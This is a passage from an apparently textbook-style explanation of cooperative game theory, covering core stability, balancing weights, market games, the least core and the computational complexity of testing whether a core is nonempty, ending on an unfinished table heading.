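Suppose there are four players. Any two of players 1, 2 and 3 can get 90 together, and so can all three, but a player alone gets nothing. A proposal gives these three players 20 each. They could leave together and take 30 each, but then two of them could drop the third and take 45 each. However the three divided the 90, some pair would have less than 90 between them and could gain by dropping the third.

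Ray (1989), in *Credible Coalitions and the Core*, gives a definition that excludes such threats. A player acting alone is always credible. A larger coalition is credible if it has an attainable list of payoffs that no smaller credible coalition within it can block. The definition starts with single players and moves up to pairs, groups of three, and so on. In the example, each pair is credible, but the three players together are not. Ray then lets only credible coalitions block, which seems like it should make more outcomes stable.

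Requiring blocking coalitions to be credible does not change the core. Suppose a coalition S can block a proposal but is not credible. Then some credible coalition T inside S can block S's plan. The members of T would get more than under S's plan, which already gave them more than the original proposal, so T could have blocked the original proposal directly. In the example, each pair could leave the four-player agreement directly and take 45 each instead of 20.

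Ray's result answers a natural objection to the core, but it covers only further deviations within the departing group S, so members of S cannot team up with outsiders. The proof also needs T to get the same payoff whether it leaves the whole group or leaves S. With externalities that may not be true, unless one of the assumptions above has already fixed a worth for each coalition.

### Objections and counter-objections

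The bargaining set, which Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler introduced in the 1960s, allows a response from players who would lose. Suppose players i and j each receive a share of a proposed division. Player i has an objection against j if i can form a coalition without j that gives all its members more than they receive in the division. Player j has a counter-objection if j can form a coalition without i that gives all its members at least their original shares, and gives any member of i's coalition who joins it at least what i offered. A division is in the bargaining set if every objection has a counter-objection.

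If players 1, 2 and 3 from the last example divide 90 by themselves, the core is empty, because every division leaves some pair with less than 90, and that pair can block. The equal division of 30 each is still in the bargaining set, because every objection to it can be answered. For example, player 1 might object against player 3 by offering player 2 an even split of 45 each. Player 3 can make player 2 the same offer and also get 45, which is more than 30. The same reply works against any other objection. The division (50, 40, 0) is not in the bargaining set, because player 3 can object against player 1 by offering player 2 an even split, and player 1 cannot give player 2 45 while keeping 50.

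Every core outcome is in the bargaining set, because nobody can raise an objection to it. The bargaining set can also contain outcomes that coalitions could block. With transferable utility, it is never empty if the game has at least one imputation. In *Cooperative Games with Coalition Structures*, Aumann and Dreze study the bargaining set, the core, and other solutions for players already divided into separate groups.

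The weakness of the bargaining set is that the argument stops after two steps. Player 3's counter-offer leaves player 1 with nothing, so player 1 has good reason to make another offer. The bargaining set is perhaps better at describing which claims people could defend in an argument than which agreements would last.

### Looking further ahead

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's stable set also discounts some deviations. No imputation in the set dominates another in the set, and every imputation outside it is dominated by one inside it. A coalition may be able to move from some x in the set to some y outside it. But another coalition can then move from y to some z in the set, so the first coalition's gain would not last.

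John Harsanyi objected in 1974 that if the first coalition's members prefer z to x, they would move to y to bring z about. His alternative, farsighted dominance, allows a chain of moves in which each coalition compares its payoffs when it moves with its payoffs at the end of the chain, ignoring any in between.

In *The Farsighted Stable Set* (2013, published in *Econometrica* in 2015), Ray and Vohra accept Harsanyi's objection but find a problem with his alternative. Harsanyi, like von Neumann and Morgenstern, treated each move as a change from one complete imputation to another, so a departing coalition could in effect choose the payoffs of people outside it. This is harmless for a single move, since the coalition cares only about its own payoffs, but in a chain of moves the outsiders' payoffs determine who moves next. Ray and Vohra therefore require coalitional sovereignty, which means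 that a departing coalition divides only what it can get by itself, and any existing group that loses no members keeps its payoffs.

With this change, farsighted stability is closely related to the core. In a superadditive game, a core division may give every coalition smaller than N strictly more than it could get by itself. Ray and Vohra prove that a farsighted chain leads to such a division from every situation with different payoffs, so the division forms a farsighted stable set on its own.

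For the three towns, (50, 35, 15) is such a division. Suppose they start from the equal split. Town 1 leaves, and its savings fall from 33⅓ to zero, because it expects to end with 50. Towns 2 and 3 now have 40 between them, less than the 50 they would get in the end, so at least one of them leaves too. All three towns are then alone with no savings, and they agree on (50, 35, 15). No such chain leads back to the equal split if towns 1 and 2 share a plant and save 40 each. Neither would take part, because each would end with only 33⅓, and town 3 cannot bring about the change alone.

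Some divisions on the edge of the core, such as (60, 40, 0), fail this test. If towns 1 and 3 share a plant and divide their savings 60 and 0, neither would gain by moving to that division, and town 2 can do nothing without them. Harsanyi's original version gives almost the opposite result. Ray and Vohra report, from work by Béal and others, that its stable sets never contain a division from the interior of the core when utility is transferable and at least one coalition smaller than N has a positive worth.

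A definition based on a single move also picks out outcomes that farsighted players could accept, which is reassuring. But the chains require a lot of confidence. Town 1 has to give up a third of the savings and trust the others to do what it expects. Dutta and Vohra, in *Rational expectations and farsighted stability*, note that each coalition in a chain only has to gain eventually, even though it may have had a better move available. Ray and Vohra (2019), in *Maximality in the Farsighted Stable Set*, address this problem and the possibility that another coalition might move first. They give conditions under which a farsighted stable set remains stable when every move has to be the best available. Newton (2020), in *Maximality in the Farsighted Stable Set Revisited*, found a counterexample to a lemma in their proof and an extra condition under which the lemma holds.

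A country thinking of leaving a treaty may also look ahead and expect some, but not all, of the others to leave too. Grabisch and colleagues build a model in which countries join or leave one at a time until nobody wants to move. In their example, charging a country for leaving can produce a larger stable treaty. An exit fee can also stabilize the (10, 10, 7) treaty. If countries 1 and 2 would stay together, country 3 gains 2 by leaving, so a fee of 2 is enough to keep it in.

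## When a stable division exists

Some games have no stable division. Suppose three players share a prize of 1, and any two of them can take the whole prize, while a player alone gets nothing. If players 1 and 2 take half each, player 3 can offer 0.6 to player 1 and keep 0.4. Player 2, who now has nothing, can offer player 3 an even split, which beats 0.4. Player 1 is then left with nothing and can make the next offer.

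In this three-player majority game, no division ends the offers. A core division would have to give every pair at least 1, so the three pairs' shares would have to total at least 3. But each player belongs to two pairs, so those shares always total 2. Majority votes over policies can cycle for a similar reason.

The three towns can run into the same trouble. Suppose a plant for all three now saves only 85 instead of 100, while the pairs can still save 80, 60 and 40. A core division needs

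x₁ + x₂ ≥ 80, x₁ + x₃ ≥ 60 and x₂ + x₃ ≥ 40.

Adding these up counts every town twice, so halving the result gives

x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≥ ½(80 + 60 + 40) = 90.

The towns have only 85 to divide, so the core is empty. The joint plant is still their best option, saving 5 more than the next best, a plant for towns 1 and 2 with town 3 on its own. The game is also superadditive, so superadditivity does not guarantee a nonempty core. If the joint plant saved 90, the only division in the core would be (50, 30, 10), which gives each pair exactly what it could save by itself.

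### Balancing weights

The calculation for the towns gave each pair a weight of ½, so that every town's share counted exactly once. Other weights can do the same job in larger games. Give each coalition S other than N a weight λ_S of zero or more. These are balancing weights if, for every player i,

(sum of λ_S over the coalitions S that contain i) = 1.

With four players, for example, the coalitions 12, 13 and 14 could each have a weight of ⅓ and the coalition 234 a weight of ⅔. Player 1 belongs to the three pairs, whose weights add up to 1. Each of the other players belongs to one pair and to 234, whose weights also add up to 1.

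Any set of balancing weights gives a test like the one for the towns. If x is in the core, then x(S) ≥ v(S) for every S, and so

Σ λ_S v(S) ≤ Σ λ_S x(S) = x(N) = v(N).

The first equality holds because the weights on each player's share in the middle sum add up to 1. If some balancing weights make the left-hand side greater than v(N), the core is empty.

The Bondareva–Shapley theorem adds that these are the only obstacles. With transferable utility, the core is nonempty if and only if

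Σ λ_S v(S) ≤ v(N) for every set of balancing weights.

Game theorists call a game that meets this condition balanced.

Olga Bondareva, a mathematician at Leningrad State University, published the result in Russian in 1963, in a paper on applying linear programming to cooperative games. Few people in the West noticed it. Shapley reached the same condition independently in *On balanced sets and cores* (1967). In *On Balanced Games Without Side Payments* (1972), he credited the theorem to Bondareva and listed his own paper as a further reference.

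### Why the condition is enough

To prove the other half of the theorem, we need to know that a balanced game really does have a core division. It helps to ask how much money it would take to satisfy every coalition smaller than N:

minimise x(N), subject to x(S) ≥ v(S) for every coalition S other than N.

If the minimum, m, is no more than v(N), the players can afford these payments and give any money left over to any players they like, and the result is in the core. If m is greater than v(N), the core is empty. For the towns m is 90, and for the majority game it is 1½.

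This is a linear program, meaning that both the quantity to minimise and the conditions are sums of the variables multiplied by constants. Every linear program has a partner, called its dual. Here the dual is

maximise Σ λ_S v(S), over all sets of balancing weights.

The minimum in the first problem equals the maximum in the second, by the duality theorem of linear programming. So m ≤ v(N) exactly when no balancing weights give a sum greater than v(N), which is the condition in the theorem.

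The argument for the duality theorem is short in this case. Let x* be a list of payments that satisfies every coalition with the smallest possible total, and call a coalition S tight if x* gives it exactly v(S). Suppose we could change each player's payment by some amount dᵢ, positive or negative, so that no tight coalition lost anything but the total for all the players fell. A small enough version of this change would also leave the other coalitions satisfied, because x* gives them more than they require. The new payments would then satisfy every coalition with a smaller total than x*, which is impossible. Therefore, whenever d(S) ≥ 0 for every tight coalition S, d(N) ≥ 0.

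Farkas's lemma, a basic result about linear inequalities, turns this into an equation. There must be weights λ_S ≥ 0 on the tight coalitions such that

d(N) = Σ λ_S d(S), for every possible change d.

If the change gives 1 to player i and nothing to anyone else, the equation becomes 1 = (sum of λ_S over the tight coalitions containing i). The weights are therefore balancing weights. Since the equation holds for any list of numbers, it also holds for x* itself, which gives

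m = x*(N) = Σ λ_S x*(S) = Σ λ_S v(S).

So for some balancing weights, the weighted sum of coalition values equals m. No balancing weights give a larger sum, by the earlier calculation, because x* gives every coalition at least its value. For the towns, x* is (50, 30, 10), and the tight coalitions are the three pairs, each with weight ½.

### Players who divide their time

Shapley and Shubik (1968), in *On Market Games*, interpret the weights as fractions of the players' time, an idea they credit to D. Cantor and M. Maschler. In their example, each coalition S has its own project, which earns v(S) if all the members work on it full time and λ_S v(S) if each gives it a fraction λ_S of their time. Balancing weights then describe a timetable in which every player is fully occupied. The core is nonempty exactly when no such timetable earns more than everybody working full time on the joint project.

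If each of the three towns gives half its effort to each of the other two, the pairs save 40, 30 and 20, or 90 in total. The joint plant does better if it saves 100 but not if it saves 85.

The players need not be able to follow this timetable. Towns cannot build half a plant, and the pairs cannot each work half the time by taking turns. Town 3 has no partner while towns 1 and 2 work together, so the three pairs could each work at most a third of the time. The timetable makes sense only if partners can put in their hours separately. Superadditivity is therefore too weak to guarantee a stable division. It ensures that the grand coalition does at least as well as any split into separate groups, but the coalitions that make conflicting demands on the towns overlap.

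### Minimal balanced collections

A finite list of balancing weights is enough to test a game, even though infinitely many sets of weights exist. A collection of coalitions is balanced if some set of balancing weights is positive on exactly those coalitions. It is minimal if no smaller collection within it is balanced. Bludov and Zuev (2025), in *Enumerating Minimal Balanced Collections*, give a short proof that a minimal collection has only one possible set of weights and contains at most n coalitions. Any other set of balancing weights is a weighted average of those from minimal collections, so a game that passes the test for every minimal collection passes it for all balancing weights.

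Three players have six minimal balanced collections if we include the trivial one that contains only N. Five of the six are the ways of splitting the players into separate groups, with a weight of 1 on each group. The sixth consists of the three pairs. In a superadditive game the splits pass automatically, so a single inequality remains:

v(12) + v(13) + v(23) ≤ 2v(123).

More generally, Shapley and Shubik note that a superadditive game needs testing only on minimal collections in which every two coalitions share a member.

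The number of minimal collections grows extremely fast. In 1965, Bezalel Peleg described a way to build them by adding one player at a time, but nobody seems to have run it on a computer before Laplace Mermoud, Grabisch and Sudhölter. In *Minimal balanced collections and their application to core stability and other topics* (2023), they generated all the collections for up to seven players. Previously, the number was known only for up to four. Laplace Mermoud and Popoli list the counts in *Combinatorics on Social Configurations* (2024).

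| Players | Coalitions | Minimal balanced collections |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 6 |
| 4 | 15 | 42 |
| 5 | 31 | 1,292 |
| 6 | 63 | 200,214 |
| 7 | 127 | 132,422,036 |

An earlier version, *Core stability and other applications of minimal balanced collections* (2022), gave 201,076 for six players. The corrected figure matches the one Bludov and Zuev obtain from a formula. They also prove that when the number of players n is large, the count is close to 2^(n² − n + 1)/n!. This approximation is still far too high at n = 7, but they have a lower bound that holds for every n ≥ 2. For ten players, who can form 1,023 coalitions, the bound gives more than 10¹⁷ minimal collections.

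The list cannot be made shorter in general. Laplace Mermoud and colleagues state the theorem in a sharp form, in which every inequality except the trivial one for N is needed to rule out some game. To find out whether one particular game has a core, it is therefore better to solve the minimisation problem above, which has one condition for each coalition. That is much less work, although it too becomes impractical as the number of players grows. *The core of games on ordered structures and graphs* (2013), a survey, says that the theorem cannot reasonably be used to test a given game. However, the list depends only on the number of players, so a computer can generate it once and use it for every game of that size. Laplace Mermoud and colleagues report that this is faster than linear programming for several tests, but it only helps with seven players or fewer.

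The theorem is more useful for proving that a whole class of games has a core.

### Convex games

Convex games, in which a player never adds less to a larger coalition than to a smaller one within it, always have a nonempty core. If players join one at a time, in any order, and each is paid what they add, the resulting division is in the core. If only the members of a coalition S joined, in the same order, they would add v(S) in total. Each of them adds at least as much in the full order, because the group they join then includes everyone they would otherwise have joined. The members of S therefore receive at least v(S), so S cannot block the division.

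Shapley (1965), in *Notes on N-Person Games VII*, showed that the corners of cores of this kind are the divisions from the different orders of arrival, and that the Shapley value is at their centre of gravity. Suppose each pair of towns could save 30 and all three could save 100. A town would add 0 if it came first, 30 if second and 70 if last. The core would be a hexagon whose corners are the six ways of giving 0, 30 and 70 to the three towns, with the equal split at the centre.

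Shapley also proved that the core of a convex game is its only stable set in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense. Every imputation outside the core is therefore dominated by one inside it. In general, a coalition that blocks an imputation has a better alternative for itself, but that alternative may itself be blocked. Games that are not convex can also have a stable core. Testing for this requires a second layer of balancing conditions, which Grabisch and Sudhölter worked out in 2021.

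Convexity is sufficient but not necessary, since the original three-town game has a core without being convex.

### Markets

Trade is the other important source of games with a core. Shapley and Shubik consider exchange economies with money in which each trader's utility for goods is continuous and concave. Concave means that a mixture of two bundles is worth at least the average of their separate values. A coalition's worth is the most its members can get in total by redistributing their own goods, and they call the resulting game a market game.

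Market games are balanced because traders can average their bundles. For any balancing weights, each coalition has a best way to redistribute its goods, which gives each member a bundle. Each trader then receives the weighted average of their bundles from the coalitions they belong to, using the coalitions' weights. Each trader's endowment has a total weight of 1, so the averages use exactly the goods that exist. By concavity, the average bundle is worth at least as much to each trader as the weighted average of the separate bundles' values. The grand coalition can therefore get at least Σ λ_S v(S), which is what the theorem requires.

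Without concave utility, the core can be empty. Suppose three people each own one chopstick. A pair is worth 1, a single chopstick is worth nothing, and a third adds nothing to a pair. Any two people can make a pair and all three can make only one, so this is the majority game again, and its core is empty. Averaging would give each person one chopstick, which is half of a pair but worth nothing. If one chopstick were worth ½ and three were worth 1½, utility would be concave and the equal division would be stable.

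The averaging argument also works for any smaller group of traders. A market game is therefore totally balanced, which means that the game among any group of its players also has a core. An example of Shapley and Shubik's shows that this is a stronger condition than having a core. Player 4 joins the three players of the majority game. All four together get 2, any three get 1, any pair from the original three gets 1, and all other coalitions get nothing. The division that gives everyone ½ is in the core. But without player 4, the others are playing the majority game, which has no core, so no exchange economy of this kind could produce the four-player game.

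Shapley and Shubik also prove the converse, that every totally balanced game is a market game. To build the market, they give each player one unit of a personal commodity, such as the player's time or labour. Every player values a bundle of people's time at the most it could earn if divided among the coalitions' projects. In this market, a group R can earn the total from the best timetable its members could follow among themselves. If the game among the members of R has a nonempty core, no timetable earns more than their joint project, so the group earns exactly v(R). In a totally balanced game this is true of every group, so the market reproduces the original game.

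The towns with a saving of 100 therefore form a market game, even though they trade no goods. This makes the theorem impressive, but it also shows how little the idea of a market restricts what each coalition can be worth. Shapley and Shubik began by asking whether some odd games that mathematicians had recently found could arise in economics, and their answer was "bad news". Starting from a game by William Lucas, they constructed a market with ten traders and ten commodities that has a core but no stable set.

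### Scarf's theorem

Without transferable utility, each coalition has a set of possible payoff lists instead of a single total, so there is no total to multiply by the weights. Herbert Scarf's *The Core of an N Person Game* (1967) gives a condition that uses the weights only to determine which collections of coalitions are balanced. Suppose every coalition in a balanced collection can secure for its members what a payoff list x gives them. The game is balanced if the grand coalition can then always achieve x. Scarf proved that every balanced game has a nonempty core, under mild conditions such as limits on what coalitions can achieve.

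The housemates' vote illustrates the difference. If the housemates can pay each other, the three pairs can get 20, 15 and 15. Half of that total is 25, which is more than the 20 that all three housemates can get together, so the core is empty. Without payments, the lists of payoffs that every pair can secure never exceed (10, 10, 0) or (0, 0, 15), and the whole house can achieve both. The other balanced collections also satisfy the condition. The game is therefore balanced in Scarf's sense, which agrees with the earlier finding that the first option is in the core.

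Scarf's condition is sufficient but, unlike Bondareva and Shapley's, not necessary. Suppose three musicians can play only as duos and cannot share their fees. Musicians 1 and 2 earn 2 each when they play together, and the members of any duo that includes musician 3 earn 1 each. Every duo can secure at least 1 for both its members, but the three musicians cannot all earn 1 at once, so the game is not balanced. Its core still contains the outcome in which musicians 1 and 2 play together, because neither would gain by leaving to play with musician 3.

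Scarf's proof includes a procedure for finding a core outcome. The procedure works on games in which each coalition has a finite number of alternatives, as Van der Heyden explains in *A Path Following Procedure for Finding a Point in the Core*. The result for other games follows by taking finer and finer approximations.

The procedure tracks two sets of n proposals, each made by some coalition. The coalitions in the first set have balancing weights. The second set gives every player a minimum payoff, chosen so that no coalition has an alternative that would give all its members more than their minimums. The two sets start with all but one proposal in common, and the procedure replaces one proposal at a time until they match. Each step is determined by the one before and can be reversed, so the procedure cannot loop, and it must end because there are finitely many proposals. A balanced collection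 of coalitions can then secure the minimum payoffs. If the game is balanced, the grand coalition can achieve them too, and no coalition can block them.

Shapley later gave a more geometric proof. He divides a triangle, or its equivalent in higher dimensions, into small cells and labels their corners with coalitions. He then follows a path of cells to one whose labels form a balanced collection. He also applies Scarf's theorem to economies with production and without money. The averaging argument still works if a mixture of two bundles is always at least as good as the worse of them. Ann, Ben and Bea's preferences for bread and cheese meet this condition, so their economy has a core.

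### When the core is empty

If three towns can save only 85 together, every division leaves some pair able to do better. One response is to ask how much better. The epsilon-core allows each coalition to fall short by up to a fixed amount ε. It contains every division of v(N) for which

x(S) ≥ v(S) − ε, for every coalition S other than N.

ε can represent the cost of leaving, such as legal fees. If ε is 5, the pairs need only 75, 55 and 35, so town 1 can get at most 50, town 2 at most 30 and town 3 at most 10. These limits add up to 90, and the epsilon-core is the small triangle with corners (45, 30, 10), (50, 25, 10) and (50, 30, 5).

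The least core is the epsilon-core for the smallest ε that leaves it nonempty. If each of the three pairs may fall short of its worth by up to ε, the earlier inequality becomes 2 × 85 ≥ 180 − 3ε, so ε must be at least 3⅓. At that value, the pairs get exactly 76⅔, 56⅔ and 36⅔, so the only possible division is (48⅓, 28⅓, 8⅓).

This division is also the nucleolus, which makes the largest excess as small as possible, then the next largest, and so on. In this example the first step alone determines the division. Suppose two more towns, 4 and 5, could save 20 together but nothing with any other town. The least core would still fix the shares of towns 1, 2 and 3, but it would include any split of the 20 between towns 4 and 5, because that split does not affect the largest excess. The nucleolus would give them 10 each.

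The least core can also give a player less than it could earn alone. In *On the closest balanced game*, Garcia-Segador, Grabisch and colleagues (2026) give an example with four companies that could earn 32, 25, 27 and 16 separately and 100 together. Companies 2, 3 and 4 could earn 88 without company 1. Company 1's 32 and the others' 88 add up to 20 more than all four can earn together, so ε must be at least 10, and 10 is enough. The least core then gives company 1 only 22, which is 10 less than it could earn alone. Schmeidler's nucleolus must be an imputation, and because the companies' separate earnings add up to 100, the only imputation gives each company what it could earn alone.

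A uniform ε also lowers the demands of coalitions that did not prevent a stable division. Garcia-Segador and colleagues instead let the reduction differ from one coalition to another and minimise the sum of the squared reductions. This finds the closest balanced game with the same v(N), whose core they call the least square core. For the three towns, it gives the same division as the least core. Their algorithm can handle up to 20 players in a few seconds. In their simulations, the core of the closest balanced game contained a single division more often as the number of players grew, and they prove that this becomes almost certain under an extra condition on the games.

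In large groups, an empty core may matter much less. Wooders and Zame (1984) show in *Approximate Cores of Large Games* that, under mild assumptions, large games have approximate cores. Suppose 101 people each own a chopstick, and a pair is worth a dollar. They can make 50 pairs, with one chopstick left over. The core is empty because the odd person out can always tempt somebody away. But if everyone gets an equal share of the 50 dollars, no group can gain as much as half a cent per member by leaving, so an organising cost of half a cent each would be enough to keep them together.

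Under the towns' least core division, each pair could still gain 3⅓ by leaving, so the division will last only if leaving costs at least that much. A grant of 5, paid only if all three towns build together, would also make a stable division possible. It would raise the total to 90, and the division (50, 30, 10) would be stable.

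## Why every coalition may have to be checked

Testing a division such as (50, 35, 15) for the three towns takes seven comparisons, one for each coalition. Each extra player slightly more than doubles the number.

| Players | Coalitions | Time at a billion checks a second |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,023 | a millionth of a second |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | a thousandth of a second |
| 50 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 13 days |
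| 60 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | over 36 years |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 40 trillion years |

A computer a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more players in the same time. Getting the numbers to compare is also often harder than comparing them. For the Swedish water project, each coalition needed its own cost estimate, which takes an engineer much longer to produce than a computer takes to check.

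### A coalition that is hard to find

Some games allow a test that skips most of the coalitions, but no test can do this for every game, as a simple example shows.

Suppose an odd number of players, n, share a prize of 1 equally, so each gets 1/n. Any majority S could get |S|/n by itself, where |S| is the number of its members, and any minority would get nothing. No coalition can block the equal division, because each majority already receives exactly what it could get alone and each minority receives more. Now suppose that one majority T, which leaves out at least one player, can get slightly more than |T|/n by itself, with the extra amount less than 1/n. T can then block the equal division, and no other coalition can.

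For example, five players might each get 0.2, when any three could get 0.6 on their own and any four could get 0.8. If players 1, 3 and 4 could get 0.7 instead, they would together gain 0.1 by leaving.

A tester who can only ask what each coalition is worth gets the same answers in both games until asking about T. Since T could be any majority except N, the tester has to ask about all of them before declaring the division stable. Exactly half of the 2^n possible groups of n players are majorities, so excluding N leaves 2^(n−1) − 1 to ask about. That is 15 for five players and about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ for 51. Asking at random would not help much. With 51 players, a tester asking a billion questions a second would cover less than 8% of these majorities in a day.

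Assuming superadditivity does not help either, because both games are superadditive. Two coalitions with no members in common cannot both be majorities, so at least one of them is worth nothing. If T merges with a coalition worth nothing, the new group has at least one more member than T, so it is worth at least 1/n more than T was originally worth, which is more than T's secret advantage.

The same questions are necessary to determine whether the core is empty. The equal division is in the core of the original game, but T's extra worth makes the core empty. Equal balancing weights on all coalitions of T's size show why. In the five-player game there are ten coalitions of three, and each player belongs to six of them, so each coalition has a weight of ⅙. The weighted sum of their worths was 1 in the original game, and T's extra 0.1 raises it above 1.

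The hidden gain in this example is small. With 51 players, T has at least 26 members, who together gain less than one player's share, so each gains less than 4% on average. A modest cost of leaving would keep them in. A larger gain would be easier to find in any superadditive game where no player alone is worth less than zero. If T could gain more than some outsider's share, it could add that outsider at the same share as before, and the larger coalition could also block. Without superadditivity, a gain of any size could be available to only one coalition and be missed unless that coalition was checked.

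The example also assumes that the tester can learn about the game only by asking for one coalition's worth at a time. Someone who knew how the worths arise might not have to check every coalition.

### Roads between cities

Deng and Papadimitriou (1994), in *On the Complexity of Cooperative Solution Concepts*, studied games with a short description that the tester can read. Computer scientists usually call a method efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Testing a division is efficient by that standard if the input lists the worth of every coalition, but only because the list is so long. For 50 players, it would take up about nine petabytes at eight bytes per number.

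In Deng and Papadimitriou's graph games, the players are cities, and each road between two cities earns income or makes a loss. A coalition's worth is the total income from the roads between its members. Fifty cities have at most 1,225 roads between them, so a fairly short table describes the whole game.

Suppose four cities have these roads:

| Road | Yearly income |
|---|---|
| A to B | 6 |
| C to D | 4 |
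| B to D | 2 |
| A to C | −3 |

Together the cities earn 9. But A and B could earn 6 by themselves, and C and D could earn 4, which makes 10. Any division of 9 therefore leaves at least one of these pairs with less than it could earn alone, and the core is empty.

The core is empty because the two roads between the pairs lose 1 in total. Deng and Papadimitriou call the roads between two groups of cities a cut, and prove that the core is nonempty exactly when no cut makes an overall loss. If a cut makes a loss, the groups on either side earn more apart than together, so no division can satisfy both. If no cut makes a loss, the cities can split the income from each road equally between its two ends. Every group then gets all the income from its own roads and half the income from the cut around it, so it has no reason to leave. For example, if the road from A to C lost only 1, this rule would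 give the cities 2½, 4, 1½ and 3, which is in the core.

This equal split of each road's income is also the Shapley value, which a computer can calculate quickly even for thousands of cities. If any division is stable, this one is. But checking whether it is stable means finding out if any of the 2^(n−1) − 1 cuts makes a loss.

### Proving that a division is unstable

Naming one blocking coalition proves that a division is unstable. In a graph game, anyone can check this by adding up the coalition's shares and the income from its roads and comparing the two totals. Computer scientists call such short evidence a certificate. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, and co-NP is the class in which every "no" has one. Deciding whether a division is unstable is therefore in NP, and deciding whether it is stable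 is in co-NP.

Stability has no obvious certificate of this kind. A list showing that every coalition gets at least its worth would prove stability, but it would have 2^n − 1 entries.

Deng and Papadimitriou proved that, for graph games, deciding whether a division is unstable and deciding whether the core is empty are both NP-complete. An NP-complete problem is one of the hardest in NP, because an efficient method for solving it would give an efficient method for every other problem in the class. The opposite questions, whether a division is in the core and whether the core is nonempty, are therefore co-NP-complete.

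Their proof starts from MAX-CUT, which was already known to be NP-complete. MAX-CUT is the problem of deciding whether a network can be split into two parts so that the values of the connections between them total more than some number K. Deng and Papadimitriou turn each connection's value into a loss of the same size, so that a valuable cut becomes a loss-making one. They then add two extra cities, joined to each other and to every original city. They set the values of the new roads so that these roads add exactly K to any cut separating the two extra cities, and so that no other cut makes a loss. A loss-making cut then exists exactly when the original network has a cut worth more than K. An efficient test for an empty core would therefore solve MAX-CUT efficiently.

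These results rule out an efficient method only if P ≠ NP, where P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. Nobody has published a proof that P ≠ NP, though most computer scientists believe it, as Basu and Sabin (2026) report in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, a December 2026 post on the blog Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow ranks the question of whether P = NP as the biggest open problem in mathematics. Even if P = NP, a tester in the earlier example with the secret majority who could only ask for worths would still have to ask about every majority.

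Every hard graph game has at least one loss-making road. If no road makes a loss, the game is convex, and Deng and Papadimitriou give an efficient test. A loss-making road also breaks superadditivity, because the two cities at its ends earn nothing apart and lose money together. The difficulty might therefore come from forcing cities to run roads they would rather close.

### Listing only the useful partnerships

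Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Complexity of Determining Nonemptiness of the Core*, assume superadditivity throughout and still find hard problems. They describe a game by listing only the coalitions that achieve something new by working together. Any other coalition is worth the most its members could earn by splitting into listed groups. For example, haulage firms that pool their trucks would need to work out joint routes for firms in the same city, but not for firms whose deliveries never overlap.

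Testing a given feasible division is easy with this description, because only the listed coalitions need checking. If an unlisted coalition could block, its worth would be the total worth of some listed groups within it. At least one of those groups would then be receiving less than its own worth and could block too.

Finding out whether the core is empty is much harder. Suppose there are six workers and two investors. Each of three teams of workers can earn 3: workers 1, 2 and 3; workers 3, 4 and 5; and workers 4, 5 and 6. The six workers together with either investor can earn 12, and so can the two investors by themselves. Everyone belongs to exactly two of these last three coalitions, so satisfying all three requires a total of at least ½(12 + 12 + 12) = 18.

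The eight people can earn exactly 18, because the first and third teams earn 3 each without sharing a worker and the investors earn 12. Giving each worker 1 and each investor 6 is then stable. But if the third team consisted of workers 2, 5 and 6, any two teams would share a worker, so only one team could operate at a time. The total would fall to 15 and the core would be empty.

This is easy to see with six workers, but with 300 workers and thousands of possible teams, someone would have to find out whether a hundred of the teams could include each worker exactly once between them. This is a well-known NP-complete problem, and Conitzer and Sandholm use it to prove that deciding whether the core is nonempty is NP-complete for their description of a game, with or without transferable utility.

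They attribute the difficulty to working out what all the players can achieve together. Once this is known, the problem becomes easy. With transferable utility, it can be solved by a linear program with one constraint for each listed coalition. The threat of groups leaving then adds no serious computational difficulty.

However, it does when only the grand coalition can transfer utility. Conitzer and Sandholm imagine a market institution that enforces payments among its members but collapses if some of them leave. Suppose five people sit in a circle, and any two neighbours could leave and get 1 each, but could not pay one another. Giving one of them 1 is enough to keep the pair from leaving, since the other cannot leave alone. The institution can keep every pair from leaving by paying three of the five people, but not by paying only two.

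If the neighbours could transfer utility after leaving, each pair would need a total of 2. Without transfers, one must choose which member of each pair to pay, and paying that person may also keep another pair from leaving. Choosing the fewest people to pay so that no pair leaves a large network is another NP-complete problem. Conitzer and Sandholm show that deciding whether the core is nonempty is therefore NP-complete in these mixed games, even when the grand coalition's total is known.

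### A short proof that the core is empty

Their result seems to conflict with Deng and Papadimitriou's, because a "yes" to "Does a stable division exist?" has a short certificate in one case and a "no" does in the other. The results differ because the two descriptions of a game make different things easy to calculate.

In Conitzer and Sandholm's games, one can show that a stable division exists by presenting one. Anyone can check it against the listed coalitions, and a list of groups that would together produce the total being divided shows that the division is feasible. Proving that no stable division exists may require proving that the players cannot produce more by organising themselves differently, which has no obvious short proof.

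Graph games have the opposite pattern. A coalition's worth is easy to calculate, but checking whether a proposed division is in the core is hard. When the core is empty, a single cut whose edges have negative total weight gives a short proof.

In *On the Complexity of Core, Kernel, and Bargaining Set* (2008), Greco, Malizia and colleagues prove that this is true far beyond graph games. Whenever a game with transferable utility and n players has an empty core, at most n coalitions are enough to prove it. This is also the limit on the size of a minimal balanced collection. The three pairs are enough for the three towns with a saving of 85, and a project among 18 municipalities would need no more than 18 of its 262,143 coalitions. To check the proof, we calculate the worths of these coalitions and of N, then confirm that no division can satisfy all of them at once, which a computer can do quickly.

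The proof is geometric. Each coalition's demand rules out some lists of payments, and the lists that remain form a solid shape with flat faces. If the core is empty, every list in this shape adds up to more than the players have to share. Greco and colleagues show that at most n of the faces, each set by one coalition's demand, are enough to establish this, so the other demands can be ignored.

This answered a question that Samuel Ieong and Yoav Shoham had left open about games described by rules. One rule might add 5 to a coalition's worth if players a and b are both present, another might add 2 if b is present, and a third might add 3 if a is present without b. Then a alone is worth 3, b alone 2, and the two together 7. Rules of this kind can describe any game, though some games need an enormous number of them. Ieong and Shoham had noticed that the Bondareva–Shapley theorem gave no obvious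 way to get a short certificate. Greco and colleagues supplied one, and their result implies that core nonemptiness is co-NP-complete for these games too. The result also covers some games in which a coalition's worth is hard to calculate, as long as a short certificate can confirm that worth.

A certificate may still be very hard to find. Checking eighteen coalitions could be enough to prove that a water project has no stable division, but someone must first work out which eighteen to check.

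| How the input describes the game | Is a given division stable? | Does a stable division exist? |
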